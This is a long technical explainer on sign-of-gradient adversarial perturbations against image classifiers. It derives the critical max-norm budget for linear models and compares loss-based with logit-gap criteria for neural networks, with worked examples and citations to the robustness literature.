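# Sign-of-gradient perturbations and the condition under which they cause misclassification

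## Classifiers, input gradients and small changes to every pixel

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, although a person would still give it the original label. A sign-of-gradient perturbation is one of the simplest ways to make one. For each pixel of an image, the attacker works out whether brightening or darkening it would increase the classifier's error, then changes every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that does. Each change is small, but they all shift the classifier's scores the same way, and together they can change its answer.

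### From pixels to logits

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. In the usual convention, set out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), a gray-scale image of h by w pixels is a vector with hw entries, each giving the brightness of one pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. A color image has 3hw entries, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. A handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28 images, is therefore a list of 784 numbers, and a picture from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 color images in ten categories, is a list of 3,072. Researchers often call each entry a "pixel", even for color images.

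A trained neural network turns the list into one score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Softmax preserves the order of the classes, so the logits alone determine the predicted class.

What matters for misclassification is the distance between the correct class and its rivals. Write z_y for the logit of the correct class y and z_j for the logit of a rival j. The logit gap is then

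$$g_j(x) = z_y(x) - z_j(x).$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) calls the same quantity the "margin". The classifier is right unless one of the gaps is negative. Suppose an image of a cat gets logits of 4.0 for cat, 2.5 for dog and 1.0 for fox. The gaps are 1.5 against dog and 3.0 against fox, so an attacker who can reduce the cat–dog gap by more than 1.5 causes a misclassification, whatever happens to the fox logit.

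Training uses a different number, the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. In the example softmax gives the cat a probability of about 0.79 and the loss is about 0.24. The loss depends on the image only through the gaps:

$$L(x) = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{-g_j(x)}\Big).$$

The loss falls towards zero when all the gaps are large and grows when any of them shrinks. Raising the loss is therefore closely related to closing a gap, but the two aims are not quite the same when there are more than two classes.

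### The gradient with respect to the image

A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number that could be varied. Training holds the images fixed and varies the network's weights, the internal numbers that determine how it turns an image into logits. For each weight, it computes a slope, which is how the loss would respond to a small change in that weight, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. These slopes form the weight gradient.

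Someone attacking a trained network holds the weights fixed and varies the image. The input gradient has one entry per pixel, and each entry is the rate at which some output of the network changes as that pixel gets brighter. If the gap between the cat and dog scores has a slope of 0.2 at some pixel, darkening that pixel by 0.01 lowers the gap by about 0.002. This is approximate because the slope may change as the pixel's brightness changes. Backpropagation computes both the input gradient and the weight gradients used in training by applying the chain rule from the output back through the layers. Computing an input gradient takes roughly one forward and one backward pass.

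The term "input gradient" needs a named output, because the loss and each logit gap have their own input gradients. With two classes, the loss gradient and the gap gradient point in exactly opposite directions, since the loss rises when the gap shrinks. With more classes, the loss gradient combines the gradients of all the gaps.

All this assumes that the attacker has access to the network's internals. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one by an attacker with full knowledge of the system, and a black-box attack as one by an attacker with little or no knowledge, who may only be able to submit inputs and see the results. Gray-box attacks lie in between. A sign-of-gradient perturbation requires only the architecture and weights, which are enough to compute the gradient. Few real attackers have that much, but the white-box case is still worth studying, mainly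 because, according to NIST, it tests a system against the worst adversary it could face. White-box methods can also help an attacker who has only query access. Carlini and Wagner point out that such an attacker can train a substitute network, attack it, and use the altered image against the real target.

### Two ways to measure a small change

An attacker who can change an image without limit can replace a cat with a dog, so the problem is meaningful only if we specify how large a change counts as small. The perturbation δ is the list of changes to the individual pixels. Its max norm, written ‖δ‖∞, is the size of its largest entry, ignoring signs. A budget of ε in the max norm means that any number of pixels may change, but none by more than ε. The Euclidean norm, written ‖δ‖₂, is the ordinary length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

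Take an image of only four pixels and two possible perturbations:

| Perturbation | Max norm | Euclidean norm |
|---|---|---|
| (0.03, −0.03, 0.03, −0.03) | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| (0.06, 0, 0, 0) | 0.06 | 0.06 |

These two changes have the same Euclidean length, but a max-norm budget of 0.03 allows the first and rules out the second. The difference between the two measures grows with the number of pixels. Changing all 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, or about 0.031, gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 1.74, while changing one entry from black to white gives a length of 1. In the max norm, the first perturbation is smaller, at 0.031 against 1.

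Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, used MNIST to argue that the max norm often ranks differences between images better than Euclidean distance does. One of the closest pairs of digits from different classes, a 7 and a 9, had a Euclidean distance of 3.21. Changing each of a digit's 784 pixels by 0.25 moves it a Euclidean distance of 7, but people can still read the noisy digit. Euclidean distance therefore places the 7 closer to that 9 than to a noisy copy of itself. In the max norm, the 7 is 0.996 from the 9, almost the maximum, and 0.25 from the noisy copy.

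### Why a per-pixel budget suits 8-bit images

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues for the max norm from the way computers store images. Digital images often use 8 bits per value, which allows 256 levels, so one gray level is 1/255 of the full range and the file discards anything finer. If every entry of a perturbation is smaller than that precision, the sensor or file does not distinguish the altered image from the original, so a classifier should treat them the same. The max norm fits this argument because it limits the change to each pixel separately, just as the precision does.

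Strictly, this argument covers only changes smaller than the file's precision. Some attacks come close to that limit. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, a network trained on the large ImageNet photo collection, misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. But the usual maximum change per pixel for color images is 8/255, and a file can record a shift of eight gray levels. For MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.25, on the grounds that its pixels encode little more than ink or no ink and people can easily read the altered digits. For these larger changes, the argument that the classifier's answer should stay the same depends on what people see.

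### What the budget misses about human vision

The max norm is at best a rough guide to whether two images look alike. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, found that images can look alike without being close in the norm. Slight rotations and shifts of 32-by-32 photos, which a viewer barely registers, produced max-norm distances of at least 0.87 out of a possible 1. They also found that images can be close in the norm without looking alike. In user studies with 399 participants, some people labeled untouched images, while others labeled versions that stayed within budgets from earlier research but were designed to mislead people as well as classifiers. The two groups often gave different labels. This shows that such budgets permit changes that mislead people, but, as Sharif and colleagues say, it does not mean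 that the adversarial examples in earlier papers were visible.

One problem with a uniform budget is that the eye is more sensitive to changes at some pixels than at others. Noise that is invisible in foliage stands out on a clear sky. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) adds that people notice shifts in red and green more readily than in blue, and replaces the uniform limit with a map of the smallest noticeable change at each pixel. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the converse example of moving a whole picture up by one pixel, which is invisible but can exceed a max-norm budget many times over.

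Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, measured where visibility begins. They showed 330 people a series of bird photographs, some clean and some with perturbations of 1, 2, 4 or 8 gray levels, and asked of each whether someone had tampered with it. People did poorly at the smallest budgets. They caught a majority of the altered images at 4 gray levels and over 80% at 8. These were viewers who had just seen examples and were looking for tampering, so a casual viewer would presumably catch fewer. Redgrave and Czajka also ran AutoAttack, a package of four strong attacks, against ordinarily trained networks at the same budgets:

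| Budget | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (ResNet-18 network) | Accuracy on bird photographs (ResNet-50 network) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 91.67% | 73.72% |
| 1/255 | 39.15% | 0.15% |
| 2/255 | 6.46% | 0.00% |
| 4/255 | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| 8/255 | 0.00% | 0.00% |

It is awkward that people can see perturbations at the customary budget, but the problem also occurs with smaller ones. The bird classifier's accuracy had already collapsed at a change of one gray level, which people mostly did not notice.

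Researchers have become more careful about calling perturbations of 8/255 imperceptible. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), which applies a perturbation of this size to models that answer questions about images, calls it small but "not strictly imperceptible". *RAID* (2025), a set of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, also declines to call its perturbations imperceptible. It reports average structural similarity, a score that equals 1 for identical images, of 0.85 at 8 gray levels, 0.63 at 16 and 0.47 at 32. Habit explains much of the earlier confidence. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms in their attacks, half of those because other papers did. Its experiments with human viewers also gave reason for caution about the obvious replacements for pixel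 norms, including structural similarity.

Zhao treats the norm more modestly, as a "threat model", a statement of what the attacker may do. In that role, a max-norm budget is useful because it is explicit and reproducible. It also makes the mathematics unusually simple, because each pixel has its own limit and changing one doesn't reduce how much the others can change.

### The 2013 discovery and the question it left

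Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning. NIST traces adversarial examples against linear classifiers in spam filters to 2004. In 2013, Battista Biggio's group and Christian Szegedy's group independently found that an attacker could produce such examples by optimization, using the model's gradients. Szegedy's group applied the method to deep networks for image recognition and coined the term "adversarial examples".

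Their method searched for the nearest image, in Euclidean distance, that the network would assign to a chosen wrong class. Carlini and Wagner describe how it worked. Since the exact problem is very hard, Szegedy and colleagues minimized a weighted sum instead:

$$c\,\|x' - x\|_2^2 + \mathrm{loss}(x'),$$

where x′ is the altered image, with every pixel kept between 0 and 1, and the loss is low when the network gives x′ the wrong label the attacker wants. The constant c sets the price of distance. Too high a price and the image hardly moves, so the label stays correct; too low and the image moves further than it needs to. Nobody knows the right value in advance, so the procedure tries one, runs an optimizer called L-BFGS to the end, adjusts c and starts again. Each run takes many gradient computations, and the whole search yields one adversarial example. Szegedy and colleagues also tried training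 networks on these examples, but Goodfellow and colleagues judged this impractical at the time because every training step would have contained an expensive optimization.

The search worked reliably, and on some datasets people could not tell the altered images from the originals. The same altered image often fooled other networks too, including ones with a different architecture or different training data. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues still called the cause of these examples "a mystery". People had suggested that it was the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps combined with too little regularization (constraints that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely). But this did not fit well with one of the 2013 findings, that shallow softmax regression, whose logits are weighted sums of the pixels, was also vulnerable.

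A successful search also did not provide a rule for calculating, from the network and the image, how small a budget would be enough. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that nearly linear behavior over many pixels was sufficient to make networks vulnerable to small changes, and used this idea to derive the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack. The same reasoning gives a rule for the required budget, which has no settled name in the literature and is called the "gradient-sum criterion" here. To a first approximation, an attacker can make the network misclassify an image when the budget, multiplied by the sum over all pixels of the absolute slopes of a logit gap, exceeds the gap itself.

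## The exact condition for a linear classifier

The gradient-sum criterion is exact for a linear classifier because the slopes of its logit gaps are the same for every image. In a deep network these slopes change with the image, so the criterion is approximate.

A linear classifier for two classes computes a single score,

$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b,$$

where n is the number of pixels, the weight w_i is a fixed number for pixel i, and the bias b is a constant. Training sets the weights and the bias. The classifier predicts one class when the score is positive and the other when it is negative. Logistic regression works this way.

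Suppose a positive score is correct for the image x. The score is then the logit gap between the correct class and its only rival. The input gradient of this gap is w for every image, and the gradient sum is |w_1| + … + |w_n|, written ‖w‖₁. A perturbation δ changes the score to

$$s(x + \delta) = s(x) + w \cdot \delta,$$

with no error term. The attacker wants w·δ to be as far below zero as the budget allows.

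### The worst change within the budget

Consider one pixel. Changing it by δ_i adds w_iδ_i to the score. Since δ_i lies between −ε and ε, this term cannot be lower than −ε|w_i|. Adding up the pixels gives

$$w \cdot \delta = \sum_i w_i\delta_i \;\ge\; -\sum_i |w_i|\,|\delta_i| \;\ge\; -\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = -\varepsilon\|w\|_1.$$

So no perturbation within the budget lowers the score by more than ε‖w‖₁. The attacker can achieve exactly this drop by setting

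$$\delta_i = -\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i),$$

where the sign is +1 for a positive weight, −1 for a negative one and 0 for a weight of zero. Every term then equals −ε|w_i|, the lowest value it can take. If a negative score is correct for the image, the attacker wants to raise the score and uses +ε sign(w_i) instead.

The bound is a case of Hölder's inequality, and Chan (2020) proves it that way in *Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks*. The pixel-by-pixel proof works because each pixel has its own limit. The permitted images fill a cube centered on x, and a linear score is lowest at one of the cube's 2ⁿ corners. There are too many corners to try, but the signs of the weights determine which corner it is.

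If the attacker instead moves pixel i by h_i in the harmful direction, that pixel contributes |w_i|(ε − h_i) less than its maximum. Leaving the pixel unchanged therefore reduces the total shift by ε|w_i|, and moving it the full distance in the wrong direction reduces the shift by twice as much. The worst perturbation is unique except at pixels with zero weight, which can move freely without affecting the shift. An attacker who gets the sign wrong on pixels that carry 10% of the total absolute weight still achieves 80% of the largest possible shift.

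Goodfellow and colleagues gave the size of the shift as εmn, where m is the average magnitude of a weight and n is the number of weights. This equals ε‖w‖₁, and it grows with the number of pixels if m stays the same. Their printed formula for the perturbation, sign(w), omits the factor ε. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) includes it when restating the argument.

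### The critical budget

The attacker succeeds when the largest possible drop exceeds the score, that is, when ε‖w‖₁ > s(x). Dividing by the gradient sum gives the critical budget:

$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{s(x)}{\|w\|_1}.$$

For a linear classifier, the sign perturbation causes a misclassification above ε*, and no perturbation of any kind causes one below it. At exactly ε*, the score is zero and the two classes tie. Zhao calls ε*, the distance to the nearest change of label, the "robust radius".

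Chan separates two problems an attacker might want to solve. The first is to find the lowest score within a fixed budget, and the second is to find the smallest change that reaches the boundary between the classes. For a linear classifier, both solutions move along the signs of the weights and differ only in step size, which is ε for the first problem and s(x)/‖w‖₁ for the second.

Take a four-pixel image x = (0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3), weights w = (2, −1, 0.5, −3) and no bias. The score is 1.2 − 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.9 = 0.3. The gradient sum is 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 3 = 6.5, so ε* is 0.3/6.5, or about 0.046. The attacker darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens the others. Here are the results for one budget just below ε* and one just above it:

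| Pixel | Weight | Original value | After ε = 0.04 | After ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 4 | −3 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Score | | 0.300 | 0.040 | −0.025 |

A perturbation of 0.04 per pixel lowers the score by 0.04 × 6.5 = 0.26, which leaves it positive. A perturbation of 0.05 lowers it by 0.325, and the classifier gets the image wrong. If the attacker brightens pixel 3, the least important pixel, by 0.05 instead of darkening it, the score ends at +0.025 and the classifier is still right.

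A classifier's robustness depends on its score relative to the gradient sum, so a high score alone does not make it robust. Multiplying every weight and the bias by ten raises the score in the example to 3, but it also raises the gradient sum to 65, so ε* does not change. Croce and Hein (2019) observe more generally, in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, that multiplying all of a classifier's logits by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, changes neither its decisions nor its adversarial examples.

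Goodfellow and colleagues tested the sign perturbation on a logistic regression model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST. With only two classes, the perturbation that raises the loss most also shrinks the gap most. The model misclassified 1.6% of the original digits and 99% of the digits perturbed with a budget of 0.25, so nearly all the digits had a critical budget below 0.25. The attacker adds or subtracts the pattern formed by the signs of the weights, which looks to a person unrelated to 3s and 7s.

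### Other norms

The same argument works for other ways of limiting the change. The ℓp norm of a perturbation is (Σ|δ_i|^p)^{1/p}, which is the Euclidean norm when p = 2 and approaches the max norm as p grows. If the attacker may use any δ with an ℓp norm of at most ε, the largest drop in the score is ε‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The ℓq norm is the dual norm of ℓp, and the critical budget is s(x)/‖w‖_q. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives a formula for the best perturbation, crediting a 1997 result by Melachrinoudis. In the notation used here it is

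$$\delta_i = -\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)\left(\frac{|w_i|}{\|w\|_q}\right)^{q-1}.$$

For the max norm, q is 1, so the exponent is zero and every pixel with a nonzero weight changes by the full ε. For the Euclidean norm, q is 2 and each pixel changes in proportion to its weight. As p falls towards 1, the change concentrates on the pixel with the largest weight. In the four-pixel example, the critical budgets are 0.046 in the max norm, 0.3/3.77 ≈ 0.079 in the Euclidean norm, and 0.3/3 = 0.1 in the ℓ1 norm, where the attacker changes only pixel 4. These budgets are measured in different norms, so the smallest does not indicate the most effective attack.

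### Several classes

With more than two classes, a linear classifier has a weight vector w_j and a bias b_j for each class j. The gap between the correct class y and a rival j is

$$g_j(x) = (w_y - w_j)\cdot x + (b_y - b_j).$$

This is again a linear score, with w_y − w_j in place of w. The two-class result therefore applies to each rival separately, and the critical budget is the smallest value over the rivals:

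$$\varepsilon^* = \min_{j \ne y} \frac{g_j(x)}{\|w_y - w_j\|_1}.$$

One test per rival is enough because the attacker needs only one gap to become negative. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, derived a lower bound on the change needed to alter a classifier's decision and showed that the bound is exact for linear classifiers.

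The easiest class to reach is not always the runner-up. In the earlier example, the cat image had a gap of 1.5 against dog and 3.0 against fox. Suppose the gradient sums of those gaps are 30 and 100. Then the critical budget is 1.5/30 = 0.05 for dog and 3.0/100 = 0.03 for fox. With a budget of 0.04, an attacker can make the classifier label the image as fox, but no perturbation within that budget can raise the dog logit above the cat logit. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) describes this geometrically. The images that a linear classifier labels as cat fill a region with flat sides, one for each class that borders it, and the smallest successful perturbation goes to the nearest side.

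The gradient sum must be computed from the difference between the two weight vectors. If cat and fox both have a weight of 0.3 at some pixel, brightening it raises both logits equally and leaves the gap between them unchanged. Adding ‖w_y‖₁ and ‖w_j‖₁ would count that pixel twice even though it contributes zero, which would overstate the attack's strength. Assuming that the attacker can move every class's logit independently is a similar mistake. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that usually no single perturbation aligns with the weight vectors of all the classes. The perturbation that most reduces cat's lead over fox, −ε sign(w_cat − w_fox), will generally differ from the one that most reduces its lead over dog.

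### Pixels confined to the range from 0 to 1

So far every pixel has been free to move by ε in either direction, but a pixel cannot be darker than 0 or brighter than 1. Let r_i be the room at pixel i, the distance it can travel in the harmful direction before it reaches the end of the scale. With two classes and a positive score for the correct one, the attacker wants to darken a pixel with a positive weight, so its room is x_i. If the weight is negative, the attacker wants to brighten the pixel and the room is 1 − x_i. Each pixel moves by ε or r_i, whichever is smaller, and the largest possible drop in the score becomes

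$$\sum_i |w_i| \min(\varepsilon, r_i).$$

The proof is the same as before, with min(ε, r_i) replacing ε in the bound for each pixel.

In the four-pixel example the rooms are 0.6, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7, so the limits make no difference at small budgets. They do matter for the image (0.02, 0, 0.52, 0), which also has a score of 0.3 under the same weights. The attacker wants to darken pixel 1, but it can fall by only 0.02. With a budget of 0.05 the drop is

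$$2(0.02) + 1(0.05) + 0.5(0.05) + 3(0.05) = 0.265$$

instead of 0.325, and the score remains positive at 0.035. To find the critical budget we solve 0.04 + 4.5ε = 0.3, which gives about 0.058 instead of 0.046.

Hein and Andriushchenko give a procedure for images of any size. As the budget rises from zero, the drop at first grows at a rate of ‖w‖₁. When the budget passes the room at pixel i, that pixel stops adding to the drop and the rate falls by |w_i|. The procedure sorts the pixels by their room, then steps through these points in order until the drop equals the gap. Sorting takes most of the time, so the running time is roughly proportional to n log n for n pixels. With several classes, the procedure runs once for each rival class j, using the weights w_y − w_j.

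Sometimes every pixel reaches its limit and the gap is still positive. If the bias in the four-pixel example were 5, the lowest possible score would be 1, for the image (0, 1, 0, 1). The classifier would then give every image the same label, and no budget would be large enough to change it. In this case, Croce and Hein's attack moves to the corner of the permitted range closest to the boundary.

Black-and-white images are an extreme case, and MNIST digits are close to it. If every pixel is 0 or 1, each one either cannot move in the direction the attack pushes it or can move across the whole range. If half of the total weight falls on pixels that cannot move, the largest drop is half of ε‖w‖₁ for any budget ε up to 1, so an attacker needs twice the budget that the unclipped formula gives.

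For a fixed budget, an attacker can take the full sign step and then clip the image, setting values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. The result is still the best possible perturbation, because clipping moves each pixel back only as far as necessary. Clipping afterwards fails when the attacker is looking for the smallest budget. For the image (0.02, 0, 0.52, 0), the unclipped formula gives a step of 0.046. After clipping, that step lowers the score by only about 0.25, so the classifier still labels the image correctly. Croce and Hein note that DeepFool, introduced by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, clips afterwards in this way, while their own attack solves the clipped problem exactly at each step.

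### Random noise of the same size

It might seem that any change of ε at every pixel would do similar damage. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by ε. Each term w_iδ_i is then equally likely to be +ε|w_i| or −ε|w_i|, and the terms mostly cancel. The average shift in the score is zero. The variances of the separate terms add up to ε²Σw_i², so the standard deviation, which measures the typical size of the shift, is

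$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i w_i^2} = \varepsilon\|w\|_2.$$

The shift in the score from the sign perturbation depends on the sum of the absolute weights, while the typical shift from random noise depends on their Euclidean norm. The difference is modest with four pixels. At a budget of 0.05 in the original example, noise typically shifts the score by about 0.19, and the sign perturbation shifts it by 0.325. Only one of the 16 possible sign patterns causes a misclassification, so random noise succeeds one time in 16.

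For a full-sized image the difference is enormous. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 entries. Let every weight have magnitude 0.001 and let the budget be one gray level, 1/255:

| Change of one gray level at every entry | Calculation | Shift in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Sign perturbation | 150,528 × 0.001 / 255 | about 0.59 |
| Random noise, typical size | √150,528 × 0.001 / 255 | about 0.0015 |

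The sign perturbation can change the score by 0.59, which is 388 times the typical effect of random noise. This ratio is the square root of the number of entries. A score of 0.01 would be more than six standard deviations of the noise from zero, so noise would almost never change the label, while the sign perturbation could overcome a score nearly sixty times as large. For random noise to have a typical effect of 0.59, each entry would have to move by about one and a half times the full range from black to white.

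Noise also has no preferred direction, so it is as likely to help the classifier as to harm it. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that it lowers the loss in many cases. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) warn in their MIT lecture notes, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, against attributing adversarial examples to poor robustness to random noise, since such noise rarely produces one.

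The size of the difference depends on how the classifier spreads its weight over the pixels. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) compares ε* with the budget at which a slightly different kind of noise changes the label with some small, fixed probability. In this noise, each pixel's change is drawn uniformly from the values within the budget. For a linear classifier, the noise budget is larger than ε* by a factor of roughly ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, up to constants that depend on the chosen probability. When all the weights have the same magnitude, this ratio is √n, its maximum. When the weights point in a random direction, it is about 0.8√n for large n, or about 310 for 150,528 entries. If only one weight is nonzero, the ratio is 1, since a single pixel decides the label and random noise moves it in the harmful direction half the time.

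In the Euclidean norm, the advantage of an adversarial perturbation over noise does not depend on how the weights are spread across the pixels. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that this advantage is a factor of order √n for every linear classifier. Rotating the coordinate axes does not change Euclidean length, so it does not matter whether the classifier uses one pixel or all of them. A max-norm budget limits the change to each pixel separately, and the sign perturbation gains its advantage over noise only when many pixels have some influence on the score.

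## Applying the condition to a neural network: loss gradient or logit gap

A deep network's logits are not weighted sums of the pixels, so the proof for linear classifiers does not cover them. It does cover a linear approximation to the network at a single image. Linearization replaces a function f near the image x with

$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x)\cdot\delta,$$

where ∇f(x) is the input gradient of f at x. The right-hand side is a linear score whose weights are the entries of the gradient. A perturbation within a budget of ε can therefore raise or lower it by at most ε‖∇f(x)‖₁, and reaches that limit by moving every pixel by ε according to the sign of its slope.

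We can choose f to be the loss or a logit gap. The loss is convenient because training software already computes it, but the logit gaps determine whether the network misclassifies the image. The two choices have different gradient sums and can lead to opposite conclusions about the same image.

### Two gradient sums

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, linearize the loss. Their Lemma 2 states that, to first order, the worst perturbation of size ε raises the loss by ε times the dual norm of the loss gradient. For a max-norm budget the dual norm is the gradient sum, so

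$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta) - L(x) \approx \varepsilon\,\|\nabla L(x)\|_1.$$

The paper defines a classifier's vulnerability as the probability that some perturbation within the budget changes the predicted label, but the lemma is about the loss. A prediction is either right or wrong, so it has no useful gradient, and the paper instead studies the average increase in a smooth loss. Training minimizes cross-entropy instead of the error rate for a similar reason.

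Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, linearize the logits. The gap between the correct class y and a rival j has the input gradient ∇g_j = ∇z_y − ∇z_j. The perturbation −ε sign(∇g_j) lowers the linearized gap by ε‖∇g_j‖₁, so the prediction is that the network misclassifies the image if, for at least one rival,

$$\varepsilon\,\|\nabla g_j(x)\|_1 > g_j(x).$$

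This is the gradient-sum criterion for networks. Dividing by the gradient sum and taking the easiest rival gives an estimate of the critical budget:

$$\varepsilon^* \approx \min_{j \ne y} \frac{g_j(x)}{\|\nabla g_j(x)\|_1}.$$

For a deep network both statements are first-order predictions and can be wrong in either direction.

The gap version takes more computation because the loss needs one backward pass, while the gaps need one for each rival, or 999 for a network with a thousand classes. Attackers often save time by considering only a few rivals. The search algorithm in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) follows the three rivals with the highest logits on CIFAR-10, five on CIFAR-100 and ten on ImageNet. This shortcut can miss a class with a low logit and a steep gap, like the fox in the earlier example.

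### Which losses guarantee a right or wrong answer

To use the loss version to predict errors, we need to know how high the loss must rise before the network is wrong. Let m be the smallest of the gaps and K the number of classes. The loss is log(1 + Σe^{−g_j}), and each of the K − 1 terms in the sum is at most e^{−m}, with at least one equal to it. Therefore

$$\log(1 + e^{-m}) \;\le\; L(x) \;\le\; \log\big(1 + (K-1)e^{-m}\big).$$

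The network is right when m is positive and wrong when m is negative. Setting m to zero gives the two loss thresholds, log 2 and log K. A loss below log 2, about 0.69, guarantees a correct answer. *On Model Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) proves this by showing that the correct class then has a probability above one half, so no other class can match it. A loss above log K guarantees a wrong answer, because the correct class then has a probability below 1/K and some other class must have a higher one.

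An input is classified correctly if its cross-entropy loss is below ln 2 (0.69) and misclassified if its loss is above ln K, where K is the number of classes. With two classes these thresholds are equal, so the loss determines whether the classification is correct. The upper threshold rises to 2.30 with ten classes and 6.91 with a thousand, and an input whose loss falls between the thresholds may be classified correctly or incorrectly.

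Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, show how this can mislead an attacker. Here is their example with numbers for ten classes, where the first class is correct:

| Probabilities | Loss | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11, 0.09, and 0.10 for each of the other eight | 2.21 | right |
| 0.49, 0.51, and 0 for each of the other eight | 0.71 | wrong |

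If the budget allows either of these outputs, an attacker who maximizes the loss will choose the first and fail, even though the second would have caused a misclassification. This happens even if the attacker finds the exact maximum of the loss, so linearization is not the cause. Robey and colleagues prove that the gaps do not have this defect. If the lowest value that any gap can take within the budget is negative, the perturbed input that gives this value is an adversarial example, and otherwise no adversarial example exists within the budget. This result holds for any network, but finding the lowest value is hard.

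The gap after an attack shows whether a single image is misclassified, but the average gap over many images does not determine accuracy. Suppose that after an attack a classifier has a gap of −0.01 on 99 images and 100 on one other. Its average gap is about 0.99, which is better than that of a classifier with a gap of 0.5 on all 100 images, yet it misclassifies 99 of them. Le and colleagues prove that a loss always ranks classifiers by accuracy under attack only if it has one value for every right answer and a fixed amount more for every wrong one, apart from an offset that may depend on the label. Neither cross-entropy nor the gap has this form. The average gradient sum over a test set is therefore a weaker guide to accuracy under attack than the ratio computed for each image.

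### A confident classifier can have a tiny loss gradient

Even with two classes, where the threshold of log 2 is exact, the linearized loss can badly underestimate the effect of a perturbation. Suppose a logistic regression model gives an image a score of 4, where a positive score is correct, and the attacker can shift the score by up to 5. Before the attack, the probability of the correct class is about 0.982 and the loss is log(1 + e⁻⁴), or about 0.018.

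The perturbation lowers the score by 5, to −1, so the classifier gets the image wrong and the loss is log(1 + e), or about 1.31. The slope of the loss with respect to the score is minus the probability of the wrong class, about −0.018 before the perturbation, so the linearized loss rises by only 5 × 0.018, or about 0.090, to 0.108. This is far below log 2, so it wrongly suggests that the image is safe.

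The score of this model is exactly linear in the pixels, so the whole error comes from the curvature of the loss. On the side where the classifier is confident and right, the loss is almost flat, and a tangent drawn there misses the steep rise near the boundary. Confidence makes the error much worse:

| Score | Loss | Shift needed to reach the boundary | Shift at which the linearized loss reaches log 2 |
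|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 4 | 37.5 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 10 | about 15,300 |

For a two-class linear model, the linearized loss always underestimates the true loss, because the loss is a convex function of the score and lies above its tangents.

The general relation for two classes is

$$\nabla L(x) = -(1 - p_y)\,\nabla g(x),$$

where p_y is the probability of the correct class. The loss gradient is the gap gradient, reversed and scaled down by the network's remaining doubt. The gradient sum shrinks by the same factor, but the signs of the entries do not depend on the factor at all. An attacker who uses only the signs gets the same perturbation from either gradient, so the loss gradient can be a poor measure of danger and still point in exactly the right direction.

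The loss gradient can also change while the classifier's decisions stay the same. If we multiply the weights and bias of the logistic model by ten, the score becomes 40, the possible shift becomes 50, and the predicted rise in the loss falls from 0.090 to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. A small loss gradient may therefore mean only that the network has large logits.

A bound based on the loss has to allow for curvature. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, prove that no perturbation smaller than ε causes an error if

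$$\frac{\ell_0 - \ell(x) - \omega(\varepsilon)}{\|\nabla \ell(x)\|_1} \ge \varepsilon.$$

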